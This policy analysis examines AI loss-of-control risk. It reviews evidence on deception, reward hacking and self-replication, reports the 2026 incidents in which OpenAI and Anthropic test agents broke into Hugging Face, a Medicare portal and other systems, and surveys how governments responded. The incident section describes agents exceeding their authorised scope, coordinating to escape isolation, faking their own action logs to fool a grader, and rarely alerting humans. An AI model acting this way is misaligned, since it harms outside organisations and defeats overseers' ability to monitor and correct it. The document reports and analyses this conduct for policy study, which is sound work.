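| Strategic deception | Misleading people in pursuit of a goal | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, but in artificial conditions that leave the model's motives unclear |
| Reward hacking | Earning a high score without doing the intended task | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible | The most rigorous study found evidence against it |
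| Autonomous replication | Copying itself without help | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals independently | Weakly plausible | Narrow experiments, few studies, or both |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning the wrong goal from good training | Weakly plausible | Narrow experiments, few studies, or both |
| Persuasion | Changing what people think or do | Weakly plausible | Narrow experiments, few studies, or both |
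| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown or replacement | Weakly plausible | Narrow experiments, few studies, or both |

Uuk and colleagues stress that "weakly plausible" describes the strength and direction of the evidence and isn't a probability, so it doesn't mean "unlikely". A property could be common in AI systems and still get this label if researchers had only studied it in poor experiments. The rating mostly reflects flaws in the experiments rather than failures to find dangerous behaviour. No study did well on external validity.

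The review's selection of studies probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It chose studies partly for their influence, and an experiment in which a model deceives its developers attracts more attention than one in which it doesn't. The review notes that even this selection produced only weak judgements. It also left out the passive route to loss of control, so it cannot show whether that route is likely.

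The biggest limitation of the review by Uuk and colleagues is the age of its evidence, which covers systems available up to mid-2025. They describe these systems as a generation behind the frontier. AISI's letter includes tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Several of the properties in the review were increasing, so its judgements may be too low for the models AISI was testing at the end of 2026.

Uuk and colleagues found situational awareness weakly implausible, yet AISI reportedly found that Astra recognised most of its tests. Newer models may be better at it, but the definitions also differ. Uuk and colleagues count a model's knowledge of itself as part of the property, and the positive studies they reviewed could not rule out that models were reciting memorised facts. A model could learn to recognise the style of a test without knowing much about itself, and recognising the test may be enough to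 cause problems for oversight. Uuk and colleagues also found their judgement especially sensitive to scoring. Stricter scores would have made the property "highly implausible", and more generous ones could have made it "weakly plausible".

There is a similar difference on self-replication. AISI recorded success rates above 60% when models took simplified tests. Uuk and colleagues asked whether experiments showed that a model could replicate by itself in realistic conditions, and called the evidence speculative. AISI also thought such replication unlikely in 2025.

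### Why weak evidence may still justify the category

Uuk and colleagues argue that governments should keep treating loss of control as a risk despite the weak evidence, because the harm could be irreversible and governments can improve the evidence by paying for better tests. Some of those tests would also help assess misuse, for which persuasion and self-replication matter too. Their review doesn't refute the theoretical argument from instrumental convergence, because the behaviour it predicts might only become visible in systems more capable than those in the studies.

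They add that some evidence may never be available. The most realistic test of whether a dangerous model could escape would be to give it a real chance to, which no responsible researcher would do. Regulators who insist on proof from real conditions might therefore get it only from a disaster.

A weakness of this reasoning is that if poor results reflect poor tests, and the decisive tests are too dangerous to run, supporters of the category could keep it whatever researchers found. The review's method partly protects against this, because a property can be rated implausible, and one was. But Uuk and colleagues also hold that the theoretical argument does not depend on results from current systems, and they do not say what finding would be enough to remove loss of control from a regulator's list.

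### Disagreement about facts and about proof

AISI's directors and Uuk and colleagues reach different conclusions, but both think current tests are inadequate, and neither claims to know the probability of a catastrophe. AISI is more worried partly because it had newer evidence, including tests of a model that did not exist when most of the reviewed studies appeared.

They still differ on which factual question matters most. AISI's directors are mostly concerned with whether AI will improve faster than people's ability to supervise it, which depends on how much AI accelerates research and whether computing power or data runs short. Uuk and colleagues are concerned with whether behaviour in experiments reflects a stable tendency that would also appear in real use. Answering one question would not settle the other, because AI might improve very quickly and remain easy to direct, or improve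 slowly and still learn to deceive its supervisors.

Different standards of proof make the gap look wider. Uuk and colleagues ask whether researchers have shown that AI systems have dangerous properties, while AISI's directors ask whether anyone has shown that safety techniques will control much more capable systems. The first standard is like that of a criminal court, which acquits without good evidence of guilt. The second is like that of a medicines regulator, which withholds approval without good evidence of safety. The evidence on AI meets neither standard, so an official can read the same experiments as reassuring or alarming.

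Uuk and colleagues think that regulators should adjust the evidence they expect to the type of risk, because loss of control has a more complicated chain of causes than many other risks and will tend to look less well supported even if it is just as dangerous. It is hard to decide how far to adjust. A regulator who demands as much evidence as for fraud may act too late, but one who demands very little could justify spending money on almost any disaster that is frightening enough and hard to study.

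## Do the AI agent break-ins of 2026 count as loss of control?

Laboratory experiments cannot settle whether an AI system would misbehave outside the laboratory. In 2026 some did, when AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into outside organisations' computers without permission. Whether this was loss of control depends largely on how the term is defined, and partly on facts that the companies took weeks to establish.

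### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off the usual cyber safeguards and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

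According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. On his website, Dubach summarises Hugging Face's timeline and counts 17,613 separate actions. Hugging Face noticed the attack first, cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the next day that its own agents were responsible, nine days after they had got in.

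Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

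The Australian case took longest to come out. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Officials said it was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of the access in August and emailed the government at a publicly available address on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. OpenAI said the agent had not opened any personal health records.

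### Four definitions applied to Hugging Face

| Definition | Does the case meet it? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI, in the informal sense | Yes | The agents attacked a target they knew was out of bounds |
| EU Code of Practice, loss of control | Probably | OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents |
| California's SB 53, loss-of-control incident | No | Nobody died or was injured |
| International AI Safety Report | No | OpenAI could shut the models down at a bearable cost |

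The informal sense of rogue AI is the easiest to apply. OpenAI had told the agents to exploit one specified weakness in a practice target and nothing else. METR quotes an agent's reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Anthropic's models are a less clear case because they treated the real systems as part of the exercise for most of each run. They still went beyond what anyone intended, but mostly by mistake.

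The EU Code treats losing the ability to direct a model reliably as loss of control, so the break-ins could qualify even though OpenAI could shut its models down. On 5 July, three days before the agents got out, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. These events are poor evidence that OpenAI could direct its models reliably. The break-ins probably count as loss of control, but the definition is meant for assessing risks in advance, and a break-in at one company may have too little impact on the EU market to qualify. The Code's reporting rules are easier to apply because they cover serious cybersecurity breaches. If they applied here, OpenAI would have had five days from 20 July to report.

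Under SB 53, it is easy to decide whether the break-ins count as loss of control, but harder to decide whether they count as deception, which the law covers even if no one is hurt. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained faked entries. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reached its graders and monitors, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

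The exemption for tests designed to bring out deception probably would not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated grader that they thought would check their records for signs of cheating, though OpenAI had never set up such a check. An official could reasonably see this as an elaborate attempt to cheat on a test, or as a warning that agents will falsify the evidence their overseers depend on.

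The International AI Safety Report's definition is harder to meet. The agents were arguably outside anyone's control for about twelve days because nobody at OpenAI realised what they were doing, but regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI began shutting down the exercises on 20 July and had reportedly stopped all work with that family of models by 23 July, apart from one version it found and shut down on 29 July. It had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure, but it could repair the damage.

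Recovery was less orderly than those dates suggest. METR found that many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Nobody has explained why. A week later, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI could regain control, but its earlier attempt to do so had not lasted.

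The Anthropic and Medicare cases don't meet the two stricter definitions either, because no one reported an injury and the companies could stop their models. So the summer's events count as loss of control only if the term includes failures that people can reverse.

### Whose failure was it?

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had called the events a loss of control. OpenAI came close to this description when it announced the findings, calling the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". On this view, the fault lies at least partly in what the developer taught its models. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards in training for probing systems outside their task, and that such probing became more common during one of the main model's training runs. An AI regulator or a testing body such as AISI would then be the natural one to act, and would need to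 examine how companies train their models as well as how they guard them.

Others describe the case as a security accident. The software developer Willison (2026) files it under "accidental cyberattacks" on his blog. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). This view focuses attention on network defences and makes the incident a matter for cybersecurity agencies and the police. It can also shift some of the work of defence to victims. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Australian politicians that organisations there should invest more in protecting their websites, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

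Hacking offences usually depend on what a person intended, so prosecutors may have no obvious suspect when AI agents break in without being told to. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it learnt who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

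Anthropic mainly blames the design of the test. It considers its incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, where the harness is the software and instructions around a model. On this view, the developer and its test supplier are responsible, and the remedy is better standards for test environments. This explanation fits Anthropic's cases fairly well, because the company had given its models false information about where they were.

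Test design also contributed to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Many were probably impossible. That explains why agents might try to cheat, but not why they would break into another organisation's systems to find out how the tasks were scored, which METR thinks was the main purpose of the attack.

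The remaining charge is corporate negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, after a monitoring tool raised an alert, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. If its conduct fell below what a reasonable developer would have done, courts and regulators that can impose penalties should handle the matter. OpenAI could reply that nobody had dealt with such an incident before, though that defence will be weaker if a similar incident happens again.

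These descriptions are compatible, because the break-ins required both that the agents be willing to attack and that OpenAI leave them a way out and overlook the signs. Choosing only one description risks having the responsible agency fix only its own part of the problem. A cybersecurity agency might close the network gap without asking why so many agents joined in, while an AI regulator might study the training and overlook a badly protected server.

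### What the authorities called it

Australia has treated its case mainly as a cybersecurity breach and a failure to disclose. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach. His government set up a task force and is reviewing its own computer systems. It is also considering whether the breach broke Australian law, and whether to make companies report AI-related cybersecurity incidents.

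At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jo Briskey, who chairs the parliamentary committee on AI, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon apologised and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not emailed. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff had seen it as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI called the breaches accidental. According to Information Age, by the time of the hearing agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents.

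Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later examined the government's handling of the case and reported that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra. If officials treat the case as a breach, they can ask familiar questions about who knew what and when without having to find out why an agent with a research task opened data it had no permission to see.

British officials have used the more neutral phrase "unsanctioned agent behaviour", which describes what the agents did but not whether people had lost control. The phrase appears in an AISI incident report on cyber testing, which METR links to in connection with similar message boards among other companies' agents.

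At the Security Council, Michael Kratsios rejected a pause and new global governance on behalf of the United States. This response concerned policy rather than whether the break-ins count as loss of control. A government can therefore take the break-ins seriously as crimes or security failures without accepting the remedies that others attach to "loss of control".

*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, attributes Anthropic's cases to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it should not be taken as the organisation's official view, so it is weak evidence of what governments think.

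### What the break-ins reveal about current systems

The evidence is clearest on capability. OpenAI reports that the agents found previously unknown software weaknesses and went from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. METR thinks that by working together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Their coordination was still uneven, as they overwrote one another's work and acted on bad predictions. METR also did not see them find a general way to fool the marker.

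The evidence on disposition is more unusual because it comes from a test that Uuk and colleagues had thought too dangerous to run on purpose. OpenAI accidentally gave its models a real chance to escape, and they took it. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack. The agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did.

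One exception was an agent that decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security. The agents seem to have had some limits, but these did not protect Hugging Face.

Anthropic's models also behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it had reached a real company. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress but cautions that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

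METR's findings have limits. Its three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, though METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

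It is also unclear how much products in ordinary use would behave this way. In OpenAI's later experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its public products could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. If independent testers confirm this, it is reassuring about those products, but not about models that companies run internally before release, often with fewer safeguards.

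None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and Anthropic saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. METR's inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, although METR thinks such investigations should answer that question, according to The Decoder.

A catastrophic loss of control would also require a system to keep going after people noticed it and tried to stop it. The people responsible for the agents didn't notice the attack for most of its duration, so the case is much better evidence about human oversight than about whether AI systems resist being stopped. The little evidence on resistance is mixed. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, one agent took the lockout for a technical fault and decided to wait for the service to recover. Others went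 back to attacking OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access that day.

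## How much priority do governments give it?

The break-ins of 2026 gave heads of government a reason to talk about loss of control, but leaders can talk about a risk without doing much about it. Their statements are a better guide to priority when considered together with which public body has the task, how much money that body gets, and which rules are binding. These signs don't always match. The UK has had a well-funded institute since 2023 and still has no law on frontier AI, while the European Union wrote detailed duties for developers before any of the break-ins happened.

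Spending is the hardest indicator of priority to interpret, because governments seldom budget separately for loss of control. For example, a team that tests whether a model can break into a network learns something about both how criminals might use the model and how likely the model is to escape, so its salaries can't be sensibly divided between the two risks.

### The UK's institute

The British government launched AISI at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, set the aim of keeping the UK and the world from being "caught off guard" by progress in frontier AI. It argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge.

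In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the UK's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the UK rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and his examples of harm were hackers, fraudsters and people planning violence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained the new name similarly, citing weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

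The renaming changed what ministers emphasised in public much more than what the institute studied, and loss of control remained part of its work. Kyle told the same audience that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and said in the press release that their work would not change. In a letter to Parliament, he wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves as AI spread through the economy and critical infrastructure. The AI Security Institute lists "risks from autonomous systems" among its priorities, alongside cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, and criminal misuse.

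Two of its teams work on the problem directly. The alignment team funds outside research. The control team, according to the House of Lords Library, designs and tests procedures meant to stop AI systems from undermining human control even if they are misaligned. In one procedure, an AI monitor flags suspicious behaviour by another system for people to examine. A separate unit in the technology department, the Central AI Risk Function, coordinates work on AI risks, including this one.

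In his annual threat update on 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, director general of the domestic security service MI5, also spoke of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that may evade human oversight and control. He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype, and was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". He thought AI might never mean anyone harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it.

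McCallum called this "the next frontier", something for MI5, the intelligence agency GCHQ and AISI to think about now. That puts it some way below the spies and terrorists MI5 already deals with in priority. His warning still carried weight because, unlike the head of an AI company, he had no product to promote. The warning prompted a question in the House of Lords in January 2026 about what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had said a few weeks earlier that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention".

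### A promise without a bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that year repeated the commitment. According to the House of Lords Library, ministers said in January 2025 that they intended to give AISI a basis in law, and in March they promised a public consultation. In June The Guardian reported that they had dropped a short AI bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session of Parliament. By December Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, was considering "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of one big bill.

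People who wanted the bill give different reasons for the delay. The LabourList opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blames "competing priorities". Hansen's *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, in the left-wing magazine Chartist, blames the influence of American technology companies and a belief that deregulation brings growth. He writes that ministers abandoned the pledge for a much weaker "Regulating for Growth" bill. LabourList's explanation would mean that the government accepted the case for a law but put other things first, while Hansen's would mean it had decided that such a law would hold back growth too much.

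Without a law, companies choose which models to submit to AISI. In September 2026, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both accounts can be true, since a company can work with the institute without submitting every model.

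A cross-party group of MPs examined this arrangement in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. They praised AISI's research but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation, they wrote, does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents. Nor does it guarantee that a company will act when the institute's assessment differs from its own. The committee found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Several bear directly on loss of control:

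- no legal power to obtain access to models;
- too few controls on how companies train, contain and internally use models before release;
- no duty to report incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The Hugging Face attack exposed the second gap most clearly. Most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them.

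*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the UK government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Burnham's statement

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. AI at first seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. By September he had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. But Eastern Eye's *Burnham eyes UK leadership on AI ahead of first Trump meeting* reported that, on his way to the UN General Assembly that month, he still spoke of finding a balance and not becoming "a doom-monger about AI".

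On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point. AISI's directors had just written to him about recursive self-improvement, and he asked them to publish the letter. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the principle that he wants other countries to adopt, which is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He called for international agreement on four guardrails:

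1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Only the first guardrail is specifically about control. The second and third would help with any serious risk from AI, and the fourth includes misuse. The first could cover both an AI office assistant that ignores instructions and a system that nobody can shut down, so countries could again accept the same wording while disagreeing about the danger.

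Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to adopt these ideas in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27 and 28 November 2027. That leaves a year for negotiation, but Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times. AISI is to publish draft standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Inc. Russia reports that the standards will be voluntary and cover the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated AI research, and risk management.

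The prime minister also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". A committee led by the prime minister can settle disputes between departments, and Breese's report suggests there have been some.

All this happened partly because a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline the week before. Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack, though investigators had not established who was behind it. If people used AI to carry it out, it was misuse and isn't evidence that AI systems are escaping control. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, thought it had taken both the attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

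Much of the practical response concerns cyber defence. The government promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which strengthens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It also ordered a review of every department's defences. It announced no new legal duty for the companies that build frontier models, but Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered AISI's help with testing.

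Spending follows the same pattern. The Prime Minister's Office says that the latest Budget adds £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the previous spending review. It gives no breakdown, but only part of the £500 million is for frontier testing, and only part of that testing covers loss of control, the risk that Burnham spoke about most. The headline figure therefore greatly overstates Britain's new spending on that risk.

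### The United States: a small centre and a voluntary accord

The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2025, after Donald Trump had revoked the order, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The centre's new tasks included developing voluntary standards for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and searching for backdoors in foreign AI systems.

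A consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises on AI standards dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists the consortium's six new task groups, which include chemical and biological security and the limitations of generative tools. None of the groups has loss of control in its title, though those on testing and on risks could take it up.

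The centre has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) puts its allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. This comparison leaves out spending on AI testing by the US defence and energy departments and intelligence agencies, which the centre also works with. Even so, the US is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it gives its main civilian testing centre a very small budget.

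That centre does have a role in the administration's arrangements for testing frontier models before release. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could give testing more influence over decisions, but would also take experienced people from a small organisation.

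Trump's statements have been dismissive. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and at the UN he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for regulation, as El Cronista reported. But his administration has intervened when it saw a security problem. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report that draws on The Wall Street Journal, says that the government temporarily halted two Anthropic models in June. The administration therefore has more practical power over frontier AI than its talk of a light touch suggests, but without published rules, developers have little idea when officials will use it.

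On 29 September Trump and leading figures from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists the company signatories as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord is voluntary and "morally binding". Under it, companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their frontier models during training and after release. They should also keep internal monitoring teams, pay for independent outside assessments, and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports and make sure they fix any shortcomings.

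The word "alignment" matters because it brings the models' own behaviour into a document that Trump signed. Training is also the right stage to monitor, since OpenAI's agents picked up some of their habits there. The specific threats listed in the accord are more conventional: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and unauthorised access to technical systems. A company could put nearly all its effort into those and still claim to have kept its promise.

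The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, the order's stated reason is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The order contains no claim that anyone has built a superintelligence in the researchers' sense. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that, for now, the order applies the new name to everything federal law already defines as AI and gives officials 60 days to work on a possible new definition.

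This makes the subject harder to discuss, because researchers who warn about superintelligence mean a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, while a federal official may now use the same word for an ordinary chatbot. The order is therefore not evidence of how worried the administration is. The double meaning could also confuse debate on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, that would ban developing superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

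Trump then set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to recommend how the federal government should respond to advanced AI. Its topics include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards for models, and how companies report breaches and hacks. If the group recommends reporting rules, they could become the first federal rules relevant to events like the Hugging Face attack.

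### Members of Congress who want more

Congress is less dismissive than the president. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, senators from both parties had proposed that the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections produced Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but that figure would include voters angry about electricity prices as well as those afraid of rogue AI.

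US House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by two Democrats and a Republican. They plan to help write AI bills. They also plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened when an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises it, and to advise Congress.

The proposal that comes closest to addressing loss of control is a new version of the FRONTIER Act by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. It would override state laws only where they are less strict. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes.

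These plans face two obstacles. Trump can veto any bill, and the Democrats fall well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Congress also has other technology policy work, including investigations of chip exports to China, data centres and surveillance. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

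### China and the dialogue with Washington

Chinese officials have accepted in general terms that AI could get out of control. China's representative warned the Security Council in 2023 about a "runaway horse", and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Officials have since given at least as much attention to who controls the technology. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes a post from late summer 2026 on a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The post accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models.

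This complaint is a problem for anyone who wants China's help in preventing loss of control of AI. A limit on who may use a model can be a sincere precaution and can also keep a rival behind. The Chinese government has reason to suspect the second motive, because the United States has tried for years to stop China from getting advanced chips.

Chinese developers also favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said these models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. Open models give Beijing a way around American restrictions, but they also make loss of control harder to deal with, because no single company can switch off every copy.

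Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Washington in September 2026, and their governments agreed to hold regular talks. The American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios, and presented the new term as accepted by both sides. China's statement a day later used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The channel could be useful even if the two governments disagree about almost everything else. Hugging Face did not know for a week who had attacked it. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, officials in Beijing might think the US government had ordered it, and a quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation. But the channel does not oblige either government to limit what its companies build, and it is too early in the talks to know whether either will.

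### Europe: binding duties and other worries

Loss of control has its strongest legal standing in the European Union, under the AI Act and its Code of Practice. But it is only one of four risks the Code singles out, and much of the rest of EU law on AI protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

European leaders now describe rogue AI as a current problem. InfoCom reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told G20 ministers in September about a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and asked for close international coordination. She supported more innovation in the same speech. Later that month, France called the Security Council session on AI, while Emmanuel Macron and the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, were leading an initiative to protect minors from algorithms.

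Some European governments also work together on testing. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute published a joint statement with Germany on making sure that developers build advanced AI safely and that governments understand its risks.

### Governments that put development first

Leaders of countries that don't build frontier models tend to focus first on access to AI. The G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025 linked AI to development, digital infrastructure and training for countries that have had little say in the technology. *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Atlantic Council, reports that South Africa, Brazil and India all insisted that development requires data governance, ethical guidelines and inclusive infrastructure. The leaders also linked reliable information to the health of democracy. The New Delhi declaration,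 three months later, had similar priorities.

Mexico's interest in AI is commercial. When G20 ministers met in North Carolina in September 2026, its economy secretary, Marcelo Ebrard, arranged for Nvidia's chief executive to visit Mexico City to promote AI there, and his ministry spoke of building a data economy. El Universal's *EU propone al G20 marco para impulsar la IA* also quotes the declaration that Mexico, Brazil, Argentina and India signed at that meeting. The declaration allows for risk-based rules "where appropriate", taking account of each country's circumstances and level of development, and preserves national sovereignty over emerging technologies.

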